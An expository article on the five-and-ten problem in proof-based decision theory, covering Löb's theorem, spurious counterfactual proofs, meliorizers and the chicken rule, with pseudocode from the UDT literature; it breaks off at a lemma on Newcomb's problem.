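# The Five-and-Ten Problem and the Chicken Rule in Proof-Based Decision Theory

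## Agents that reason about their own source code

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between five dollars and ten dollars. It cares only about the money, and it can read and reason about its own source code. It should take the ten. But one natural design for such an agent is to search for formal proofs about what each action would lead to, then take the action with the best proven result. An agent designed this way can take the five because it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. The best-known fix is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it can prove it will not take.

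Agents of this design are called proof-based agents. Most of the work on them appeared from 2011 onwards, in posts on the forum LessWrong and in technical reports of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It relies on a few older results in mathematical logic, especially a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire. He explained that the theorem is of interest because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

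### The problem as a pair of programs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the five-and-ten problem as two programs, one for the agent and one for the universe around it. The universe is short:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

Here A() is a run of the agent's program, which returns either 5 or 10. U runs the agent and pays out the number it returns. From now on, A denotes the agent's action and U denotes the payoff.

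The agent has the text of both programs, including its own. A program can contain its own text through a standard programming technique called quining, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees is always available. The diagonal lemma lets formulas of arithmetic refer to themselves in much the same way. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the word "quining" for both techniques.

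The problem is trivial from the outside. A designer can plug in different agents and observe that those that return 10 earn more. Textbook decision theory takes this outside view when it assumes a function f from actions to payoffs and asks for the action a that maximizes f(a). The agent inside U has no such function to try out. Its program is fixed, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action. A decision theory must therefore define what "would happen" under the other action. The usual Bayesian definition, the probability of a payoff given an action, fails for an agent that is certain of its own behaviour. If the agent assigns probability 0 to taking the five, the probability of any payoff given the five is 0/0.

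### Predictors and copies

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, shows how an agent can do worse by leaving its own program out of its deliberations. A predictor places $1,000 in one box. It places $1,000,000 in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to take both. The agent then chooses. The argument for taking both is that together they hold $1,000 more than the second box alone, whatever the second box contains. Yet if the predictor is good, the agents that get the $1,000,000 are the ones that take only the second box.

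Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, makes the predictor perfect by letting it run the agent:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, else 0
    return box2 if A() = 1, else box1 + box2
```

Action 1 is to take only the second box, and action 2 is to take both. The first call to A is the prediction, and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same program and so return the same answer, which leaves two possible payoffs: 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. An agent that held the contents of box2 fixed while varying its own choice would consider payoffs of 0 and 1,001,000, which U never returns. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to recognise the A inside U as itself, but nobody needs to mark the copies for it. One commenter under the post noted that the agent can handle even a scrambled version of U, as long as it can prove that version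 equivalent to the original.

Soares and Fallenstein make the point with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, counts only what an action causes. An agent that follows it therefore treats the other player's chance p of cooperating as fixed, computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. The other program does the same computation, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Neither action causes the other, but they are logically linked and cannot differ. Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defection is rational even against a perfect copy. The case is a reason to want an agent that reasons about its own output only for those who think the agent should get the 2. The argument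 does not require perfect copies. Against an opponent that matches the agent's action nine times in ten, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes such logical links into account. A UDT agent asks what follows if its algorithm gives one output rather than another, wherever that algorithm runs, and gives the output with the best consequences. It is called "updateless" because the agent also does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before it learnt anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game in which Alice loses more money the more strongly Bob believes that her card is high. She could show a low card and lose nothing, but then Bob could infer that her card was high whenever she didn't show it. Committing never to show her card costs her 25 cents on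 average, against 50 cents for showing low cards. This feature plays no part in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent observes nothing before it acts. In proof-based versions of UDT, "what follows" means what can be proved, so the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a then U = u" and compares the values of u.

### Conditionals with false antecedents

The "if … then" in these statements is the material conditional of mathematical logic. P → Q is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. Under this reading, "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" holds for every n, including 7. A conditional with a false antecedent is also true, whatever follows the arrow.

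If a program that always returns 10 replaces A in the five-and-ten universe, then "if A = 5 then U = 5", "if A = 5 then U = 0" and "if A = 5 then U = 1,000,000" are all true, because A is not 5. In Slepnev's version, it is true of a deterministic universe that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear.

The truth of these conditionals is therefore not enough to rank the actions. Provability might work better, since a theory does not prove every truth, but that depends on how much the theory proves about the agent. It proves too much about the program that always returns 10. Running the program shows that A ≠ 5, and "if A = 5 then U = 0" follows by pure logic. A conditional proved this way, from the falsity of its antecedent, is called a spurious counterfactual.

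Conversely, if a theory proves both "if A = a then U = 0" and "if A = a then U = 10", it also proves A ≠ a, because U has only one value.

### Peano arithmetic, the box and the oracle

The agent's theory determines which conditionals it can prove. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They cover zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

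PA can only talk about numbers, but any text can be coded as a number, including a program, a record of the steps in its run, or a proof. "A() = 5" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number codes a complete run of A that outputs 5. PA can also express the mechanical check of whether a number p codes a correct proof of a sentence P. We write □P for the sentence "some number codes a proof of P in PA". Since □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, PA can prove things about it.

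The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three conditions on the box, which Löb formulated:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

Condition 1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation. Condition 2 holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P can be combined into a proof of Q. Condition 3 is condition 1 formalized as a theorem of PA.

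A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the actual natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is PA with the added axiom □⊥, "a contradiction is provable in PA", where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is also consistent by Löb's theorem, but it is unsound because its new axiom is false.

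Inconsistency and unsoundness are easy to confuse. In one step of his argument, Slepnev considered a theory that proves A ≠ 1 even though the agent goes on to return 1. He called this theory inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. "Inconsistent" would have been right for an ordinary program, because PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, so it would also prove A = 1 and contradict itself. This reasoning does not apply to Slepnev's agent because it consults an oracle.

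A provability oracle is an idealised device that correctly reports, for any sentence, whether PA proves it. No computer can do this. A computer can search through all possible proofs and will find a proof of P if one exists, but if none exists it searches for ever and never answers "no". Slepnev builds the device from a halting oracle, an equally imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops. The agent asks it about the program that searches for a proof of P. With the oracle, he does not have to limit the length of proofs by a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe program determines. PA can express "the oracle answers yes about P" as □P, but it cannot always prove which answer the oracle gives.

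### Löb's theorem

Nearly everyone who works with PA takes it to be sound. If it is, then □P → P is true for every sentence P: whatever has a proof is so. One might expect PA to prove all these sentences, or at least the harmless-looking ones. Löb's theorem rules this out except where the result is trivial:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. PA immediately proves □P → P for such a sentence P, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, and therefore true. The forum post *Open technical problem* gives an informal reading of the theorem, in which someone who believes that believing a prophecy would bring it about will believe the prophecy.

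The proof uses only the three conditions and the diagonal lemma. Suppose PA proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. B ↔ (□B → P), by the choice of B.
2. □B → □(□B → P), from line 1 with conditions 1 and 2.
3. □B → (□□B → □P), from line 2 with condition 2.
4. □B → □□B, which is condition 3.
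5. □B → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → P, from line 5 and the supposition that PA proves □P → P.
7. B, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □B, from line 7 with condition 1.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The supposition enters only at line 6. PA can also carry out this argument about itself, so it proves the sentence □(□P → P) → □P. Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem in this form, which is also the characteristic axiom of provability logic, the modal logic of the box.

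Let P be "2 + 2 = 5", and suppose PA proves ¬□(2 + 2 = 5). A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so PA also proves □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. LaVictoire goes through the same reasoning in the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. The argument works for any sentence, so a consistent PA can never prove that a sentence has no proof, and therefore cannot predict any "no" from the oracle. When P is ⊥, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency.

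Löb's theorem can also determine what an agent does. Barasz and colleagues study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves □C → C because FairBot is written to cooperate if such a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, so the two copies cooperate. Any agent with a rule of the form "do this if there is a proof that you do it" satisfies the premise of Löb's theorem in the same way.

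### Models of PA in which a contradiction is provable

A model of PA is a collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model, but there are many others. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which predates his incompleteness theorems and is compatible with them, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every model of PA. Papadopoulos observes in lecture notes on logic that one can therefore establish a theorem of PA by checking it in all models. A single model in which a sentence fails is enough to show that PA does not prove it.

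Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, PA has a model M in which □⊥ ("some number codes a proof of a contradiction") is true.

Some object p in M plays the part of the number that codes the proof. It cannot be an ordinary number, because PA proves of each ordinary number n that n codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves holds in M. The Open Logic Project's textbook gives this argument. So p is a nonstandard number, larger than all the ordinary ones. In a countable nonstandard model, the ordinary numbers come first, followed by blocks of nonstandard numbers. Each block is ordered like the integers, with no first or last member, and there is another block between any two. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models* describes this order for models of true arithmetic, and it is the same for models of PA.

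Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, examines the list of axioms used in the "proof" with the code p, which M also codes by a number. PA can prove that any ordinary finite list of its own axioms is consistent, so M cannot contain a contradiction derived from such a list. The list used in p must therefore be nonstandard. Some of its entries count as axioms of PA in M but are infinitely long when viewed from outside, so they are not actually formulas, and nobody could write the proof down.

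A contradiction implies everything, so □P holds in M for every sentence P, including 2 + 2 = 5. But 2 + 2 = 5 is still false in M, because PA proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and M is a model of PA. Sums have their usual values in M, but □P holds there even when PA does not prove P.

A small program shows what this means for agents:

```
D():
    if the oracle reports that PA proves 2 + 2 = 5: return 5
    else: return 10
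```

If D replaces A in the five-and-ten universe, D in fact returns 10 and U pays 10. PA cannot prove this, because to prove D = 10 it would have to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof. D returns 10 in the standard model and 5 in M. In every model, D returns one of these two numbers and U pays the number D returns, so PA proves that much, but it does not prove which number D returns.

The conditional "If D = 5 then U = 0" is true because D is not 5, but PA does not prove it, because it fails in M, a model of PA where D = 5 and U = 5. PA does prove "If D = 5 then U = 5", which holds in every model. M also rules out a proof of any other false payoff for taking the five. For the program that returned 10 outright, PA proved both conditionals. Slepnev similarly says that with the oracle, the universe is as deterministic as before, but its determinism is out of the formal system's reach.

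## The agent that proves it should take five dollars

The program D chose its bill by asking the oracle about 2 + 2 = 5, a sentence with no bearing on money. An agent designed to earn money has to ask about payoffs instead. Demski and Garrabrant print a program that does this. It runs in the same universe as before:

```
A():
    spend some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
      "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)",
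      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    return 5 if one of the proofs has x > y, and 10 if none has
```

Here x is a proven payoff for taking the five and y is a proven payoff for taking the ten. The agent searches for a proof that the five pays more. It takes the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the ten is worth more, so one would expect the search to fail.

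### The proof

Let P be the sentence on the agent's list with x = 5 and y = 0, which is "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". For now, suppose that "some time" is long enough to find any proof that exists, or that the agent consults a provability oracle instead of searching. (We consider later whether Löb's theorem still applies to a search with a fixed limit.) From the text of the two programs, PA proves each of the following lines.

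1. If □P, then the agent finds a proof of P. *(Assumes that the agent finds the proof.)*
2. If the agent finds a proof of P, then A = 5, because 5 > 0. *(Assumes that the agent acts on the proof.)*
3. If A = 5, then U = 5, by the universe's code.
4. If A = 5, then A ≠ 10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" has a false antecedent and is true.
5. If A = 5, then P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, from lines 1, 2 and 5.
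7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and returns 5. This last step again relies on the two marked assumptions, now applied to the program's actual run rather than to what PA can prove about it.

The proof never uses the actual payoff for taking the ten-dollar bill, so it would still work if the bill were worth a million dollars.

The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent to a simpler one that takes the five if it can prove that it will take the five. The reduction is exact in this universe because P and A = 5 are equivalent. By line 5, A = 5 implies P. Conversely, suppose that P holds and A = 10. Then U = 0 by P, but U = 10 by the universe's code, which is impossible, so A must be 5. PA can reproduce both arguments, so it proves the equivalence, and therefore proves P if and only if it proves A = 5. The post gives the example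 of an agent that can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to drink the coffee unless it can prove that it will kill itself. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. FairBot cooperates with its copy for the same reason, though in that case the outcome is good.

As with FairBot, two outcomes look stable at first. If P has no proof, the agent returns 10, the universe pays 10, and P is false. If P has a proof, the agent returns 5 and P is true. Löb's theorem rules out the first outcome, though a reader who didn't know the theorem would probably expect it. The theorem applies because PA can prove □P → P from the text of the two programs.

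Searching longer for proofs doesn't help this agent. With a very short search it misses the proof and takes the ten by default, but with a long search it finds the proof and takes the five.

### Why PA stays consistent

PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", which follows from the universe's code. This is consistent with P, which implies that U = 0 if A = 10, because the two conditionals together prove only that A ≠ 10, and this is true, since the agent returns 5.

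PA could not prove what D returns, because D's output depended on a "no" from the oracle. This agent returns 5 because a proof exists, and PA can verify that proof. PA therefore proves A = 5, so A = 5 holds in all models of PA, including those with a nonstandard "proof" of a contradiction.

The agent's list has nine sentences, one for each pair of x and y. PA proves exactly three of them, those with x = 5. It refutes "if A = 5 then U = 0" and "if A = 5 then U = 10", because A = 5 and U = 5. It proves all three versions of the conditional about the ten, because A ≠ 10. One of the three provable sentences gives the payoffs a person would give, 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and the agent may well prove it first. This doesn't change what the agent does, because the agent responds only to proofs of sentences with x > y, and P is the only provable sentence of that kind.

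P is true only because of how the agent responds to a proof of it. If the agent found a proof of P and returned 10 anyway, the universe would pay 10 and P would be false. PA would then have proved a falsehood, which cannot happen because PA is sound.

### Which agents the proof applies to

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from □P to A = 5. It considers an agent that stops at the first proof it finds that ranks the two actions, then takes the higher-ranked one. Even if PA proves P, this agent might first find a proof of some other sentence that ranks the ten higher, and take the ten. To get from □P to A = 5, PA would have to show that no such proof comes before the proof of P. The post concludes that "the agent proves P" can mean two things in the argument, either that a proof of P exists or that a particular search finds one before it stops.

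The objection is right about an agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first ranking it proves. In the five-and-ten universe as written, the real payoffs follow almost immediately from the universe's code, so this agent finds them early and takes the ten, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. They concede that their own example cheats slightly by treating the actions differently, since its agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default.

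But the objection does not apply to the agent as printed, which keeps searching when it finds a proof that favours the ten. Every proof that favours the five makes it return 5, so an earlier proof of this kind could only make it return 5 sooner. Line 2 can be restated to allow for this, and the argument then works. The post also considers an agent that searches only for P. It accepts that the proof works for that agent but calls the result uninteresting, because the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement.

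The printed agent does have something of this character, but there are good reasons to build agents like it. Fallenstein calls them "meliorizers" in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. A meliorizer has a fallback action, and switches to another action only if it can prove within a time limit that the other action yields more. This design is sensible in a complicated world, where an agent will rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best, but may be able to prove that one action improves on another. The printed agent is essentially a meliorizer with the ten as its fallback and the five as the alternative.

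Whether the meliorizer goes wrong depends on its fallback. With the five as its fallback, it switches to the ten if it can prove that the ten pays more. It can prove this from the universe's code, so it takes the ten. It goes wrong when its fallback is already the better action.

Fallenstein contrasts meliorizers with a kind of agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013, which takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is a payoff of at least 7, the agent can take the ten, because PA proves "if A = 10 then U ≥ 7". A spurious proof of "if A = 5 then U ≥ 7" can't lead it to take the five. If it did, the antecedent would be true and the consequent false, since the five pays only 5, and a sound theory does not prove false conditionals. The agent relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, whose antecedent is true, so it never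 has to estimate what the other action would have paid. The drawback is that the agent doesn't maximize its payoff. With a goal of at least 4, it might just as well take the five.

An agent that compares actions needs a payoff for each of them, including those it won't take. Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. As Fallenstein presents the design, the agent looks for a proof of "if A = a then U = n" for every action a, and takes the action with the highest n. If it has proved a spurious payoff for the ten, such as 1, it takes the five. The logic allows this because taking the five makes the conditional about the ten vacuously true.

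*A different angle on UDT* describes an agent that compares actions without this risk. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten universe, it starts with a payoff of 10. PA can't prove that taking the five yields 10, because if it did, the agent would take the five and get 5. PA does prove that taking the ten yields 10, so the agent takes the ten and never considers lower payoffs. Modal UDT, a later formal version of this design, has difficulties of its own.

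### A malicious proof searcher

If the trouble lay only in the way the printed agent treats its default, one could write an agent that accepts a good argument for any action, and the problem would be over. cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, wrote such an agent and showed how to mislead it. (cousin_it is Slepnev's name on LessWrong.)

The agent receives a proof as input. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works out what to do by its own means. In a first attempt, the proof was supposed to be about the agent's behaviour on that very proof. This cannot work, because the proof would have to contain its own complete text and other text besides. So cousin_it introduced a program Q that generates the proof, and let the proof refer to Q:

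```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    else: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of the sentence
      "(A(Q()) = a → U() = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u)":
        return that a
    otherwise: decide by other means
```

In this code, P is whatever proof the agent receives, and action 1 is taking the five. The sentence the agent requires is a reasonable standard of optimality, since it specifies the payoff of a and that no alternative has a higher one. The agent applies this standard to every action.

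Let X be the sentence of this form with a = 1 and u = 5: if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it returns anything else, the payoff is at most 5. Let Q be a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. X mentions Q and Q searches for a proof of X, but quining resolves the circularity.

Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of X and passes it to the agent. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, so the universe pays 5. The first half of X is therefore true, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. All of this follows from the text of the programs, so the theory proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and earns 5, when any other action would have earned it 10.

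The two marked assumptions of the earlier derivation hold here. Q ignores every proof except a proof of X, so no earlier proof can interfere, and the agent acts on any valid proof of optimality it receives. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the theory, identified these two features in a comment as the source of the danger. Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in rejecting the natural arguments. Q's search still finds a proof of X, because the agent will act on the result.

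For any action with a known payoff, not just action 1, one can write a Q that leads the agent to take it. From this, cousin_it concluded that a proof searcher can be unsafe for a UDT agent even if all its proofs are guaranteed to be valid, since valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions.

Q is an artificial program that nobody would write except to mislead the agent. More worryingly, the post describes how a similar search could arise by accident. Suppose somebody inserts a long, complicated computation into the "else" branch of U, which still returns 10. A genuine proof that action 2 is best has to establish what that branch returns, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent does not reach the "else" branch and so doesn't depend on what happens there. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof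 is the shorter of the two. A designer might innocently have the agent look first at the actions that are likely to have short proofs, and get the spurious one.

In one variation, the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is then the right choice, but the agent may choose it because of the same spurious proof, without having established anything about the alternative. A designer who saw the agent succeed here would learn nothing about how it behaves when the computation returns 10.

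Demski and Garrabrant apply the same point to their concession about short proofs. If the universe is harder to predict but provably behaves the same, they write, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. An agent that acts on the first ranking it proves is then at risk again, though the Löbian derivation doesn't apply to it unchanged. In the comments on cousin_it's post, orthonormal asked whether someone could rewrite the universe so that an agent that enumerates proofs by length would find a chosen spurious proof first, and gRR proposed several such universes. cousin_it replied to an early version that "if S is provable, then S" isn't evident for the intended spurious sentence S, because the agent could find a different proof earlier.

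In a later version, gRR had the universe search for a proof of the spurious sentence and set the payoffs accordingly. That made the sentence provable, but gRR then noticed that it was provable whichever agent was playing. No agent could have got the 10 in that universe, so the example was not evidence against any of them. A further attempt used a universe that reasons in a stronger theory, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. cousin_it gave an example showing that one step of this attempt fails for some agents and universes. Working out exactly when the search order protects an agent is harder, and requires an agent that can reason about its own search order.

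### The origin of the problem and its name

cousin_it credits Benja Fallenstein with being the first to point out that spurious proofs pose a problem for UDT. Nesov and orthonormal then asked for a formal version, which led to the example with Q. Fallenstein's own note, from the following year, already uses "5-and-10 problem" as an established name. One of its links leads to a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an older post about a forerunner of UDT, so the name probably comes from discussions of that theory.

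Besides the Löbian argument, the five-and-ten problem has an informal version, which the LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes. An agent supposes that it takes the five. It knows that it always takes the most money, so it infers that five dollars must be more than ten, and so it takes the five. The entry treats the problem with UDT-like theories as another version, which some people call the heavy ghost problem.

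The informal argument fails because it assumes that the agent optimizes for money, which is false if the agent takes the five. An agent that knew some arithmetic would notice that if it takes the five and optimizes for money, then 5 is more than 10. It ought to conclude that it won't take the five or that it doesn't optimize for money. The formal argument has no such premise, because PA proves lines 1 to 7 from the code of the two programs, and all of them are true.

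### Is the problem a confusion?

In a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, one reader wrote that they had thought Löb's theorem was about the impossibility of proving that a statement is unprovable, not about proving false things. But P is true. If it were false, the objection would be serious, since PA proves only truths. P seems false because in ordinary English "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" describes what would happen, and the agent would actually get ten dollars. The material conditional doesn't describe what would happen. Löb's theorem needs only a proof of □P → P, which lines 1 to 6 supply. The mistake is in the design of the agent, which treats a proven material conditional as a prediction of what an action would bring about.

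The agent has all the information it needs to work out that it will get ten dollars if it turns down the five. It has the universe's code, from which PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" in very few steps. The same reader suspected that the agent hadn't been told about the ten dollars, which would explain why it takes the five. But it takes the five because its rule for using proofs makes it disregard that short proof.

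One commenter on cousin_it's post makes the more radical complaint that the program there isn't an instance of UDT at all. UDT tells the agent to choose the policy that would have the best results, which requires comparing alternatives that could really have occurred. The agent with Q instead accepts a proof that rules the alternatives out, and any choice is optimal if it is the only one. This is a fair description of what goes wrong, but if the definition of UDT presupposes the comparison, we can't use it to explain how a deterministic program should make one. Proof-based agents were an attempt to answer that question with ordinary logic.

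In a sense, the printed agent is just badly written. Its designer wanted an agent that takes the larger bill, and a different rule for using proofs would achieve that in this universe. But the code doesn't look wrong to someone who hasn't heard of spurious proofs, and testing may not reveal the fault. An agent that takes the ten after a short search will take the five after a long one, and an agent that chooses correctly when a branch of the universe is short may choose wrongly when the branch is long. A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* treats the problem as a general test for decision algorithms, which asks what the agent's reasoning would look like in a world where it takes the five and whether that reasoning can sustain itself. Many algorithms will pass, and the reply adds that one usually has to alter an algorithm before running the test on it. On this view, the printed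 agent is a deliberately broken design that shows what a sound one must avoid.

Another commenter on that post suggested that the agent could learn from its mistake. "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, and an agent that sees itself take five dollars when ten were on offer has evidence against it. This might answer the informal argument, but it does not help the agent that relies on P, because all that agent observes is that it took the five and got five, which agrees with P. Only the payoff for taking the ten would correct it, and it never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a general pattern in which an agent wrongly estimates that an action is bad, avoids it, and so never gets the feedback that could correct the estimate.

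### Uncertainty about the universe and about the hardware

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can still have this problem when it is uncertain about its situation. An agent that is 95% certain it is in a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble when it reasons about that 95% case. Many people hope that uncertainty makes the problem disappear, since real agents are never certain about their situation.

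Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to the five-and-ten universe and 0.05 to a universe that pays nothing whatever it does. It takes the five if it can prove that the five has the higher expected payoff, and otherwise takes the ten. If it finds a proof of P, it computes an expected payoff of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 dollars for the five and 0.95 × 0 = 0 dollars for the ten, so it takes the five. □P therefore still implies A = 5. A = 5 also still implies P, because P is about what the program U returns, which doesn't depend on the probability the agent assigns to being in U. Löb's theorem then gives P as before. For the agent to take the ten despite a proof of P, the other universe would have to pay over $95 more for the ten than for the five, because 0.05 × 95 = 4.75, and the agent would then be right only by accident.

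Making the agent uncertain about its own action seems more promising, though it can still lead the agent to reason badly. An agent that knows its source code perfectly may still doubt that its hardware will execute the code correctly. If there is always a small chance of a fault, the agent can't be certain that it won't take the ten, so the probability of a payoff given the ten is no longer 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. It would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would probably do other harmful things too. It therefore expects the right path to end badly, and goes left. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning is faulty, because its expectation is based on how it would behave when damaged rather than on the path itself.

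In the discussion of the example with Q, a commenter called Dmytry proposed giving the agent a tiny probability of changing its mind, so that the spurious proofs fail. In reply, cousin_it raised Newcomb's problem, where the prediction and the choice are two runs of the agent. Let V be the random variable that occasionally makes the agent act at random. The designer has to say whether both runs use the same V. If they do, a random change in the choice comes with the same change in the prediction, so the agent can see that they are connected. But then the problem description in effect includes the location of the agent's copies, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself. If each run has its own V, a random change in the choice is no evidence about the prediction, so the agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, much as causal decision theory does. To do better, it must find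 out how the outputs of the two runs are logically related, which is the question the proof-based agents faced in the first place.

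## The chicken rule in an agent with a provability oracle

The agent in the previous section found a proof of the spurious sentence P and therefore took the five, which made P true. Slepnev's December 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that would respond to such a proof by making its conclusion false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so it cannot contain such a proof.

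The agent can ask an oracle what a formal theory S proves. We take S to be PA unless we say otherwise. The agent works in three steps:

```
A():
    1. for each action a:
           if S proves "A() ≠ a", return a at once
    2. for each action a:
           find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
           if there is none for some a, break down and cry
    3. return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2
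```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which makes the agent do whatever S proves it won't do. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Without step 1, the agent would only compare proven payoffs, and that kind of agent can take the five after proving a spurious payoff for the ten.

Vladimir Nesov came up with the rule. In a comment on the post, he said he had formulated it explicitly that April as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He and others were then discussing agents without oracles on a decision theory mailing list. A few days before the post appeared, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gives a much nicer result in that setting. Slepnev confirmed this account. *UDT with Known Search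 Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) also credits the rule to Nesov.

One reader doubted that the oracle was well defined, since the agent asks it about sentences that mention the agent, and the agent calls the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks whether an ordinary search through the proofs of S will ever reach a given sentence. That search makes no calls to the oracle, so the agent never asks whether a program that uses the oracle will halt. S needs only weak assumptions about the oracle. Slepnev thought it was probably enough for S to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

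### The agent takes the ten

In the five-and-ten universe, PA proves the real payoffs, "if A = 5 then U = 5" and "if A = 10 then U = 10", from the universe's code. In step 1, the agent asks whether PA proves A ≠ 10 and whether PA proves A ≠ 5. If either answer were "yes", the agent would take an action that PA had proved it does not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so both answers are "no" and the agent goes on to step 2.

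After step 1, the agent can't find a spurious payoff. A proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0", combined with the real payoff for the ten, would give a proof of A ≠ 10, and the agent established in step 1 that no such proof exists. It therefore finds a payoff of 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and takes the ten.

The Löbian argument from the previous section now fails at the step from □P to A = 5. P was the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose that step 1 considers the ten first. PA then proves each of these lines:

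1. If □P, then □(A ≠ 10), because PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10".
2. If □(A ≠ 10), then A = 10, by the chicken rule.
3. If A = 10, then U = 10, so P is false.
4. □P → ¬P, from lines 1 to 3.

PA proved □P → P for the earlier agent, so by Löb's theorem it also proved P. With this agent, however, a proof of P would make P false. If step 1 considers the five first, line 2 has an exception, but only if PA is inconsistent.

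### The two lemmas for Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, in the version where the predictor runs the agent. Action 1 is to take only the second box, and action 2 is to take both. He proves two lemmas to show that the agent returns 1.

**Lemma 1. S proves "if A = 1 then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2 then U = 1,000".**

These are the only payoffs possible when both calls to A return the same answer. S can prove this from the code of U alone, so the lemma holds for any program A.

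**Lemma 2. If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.**

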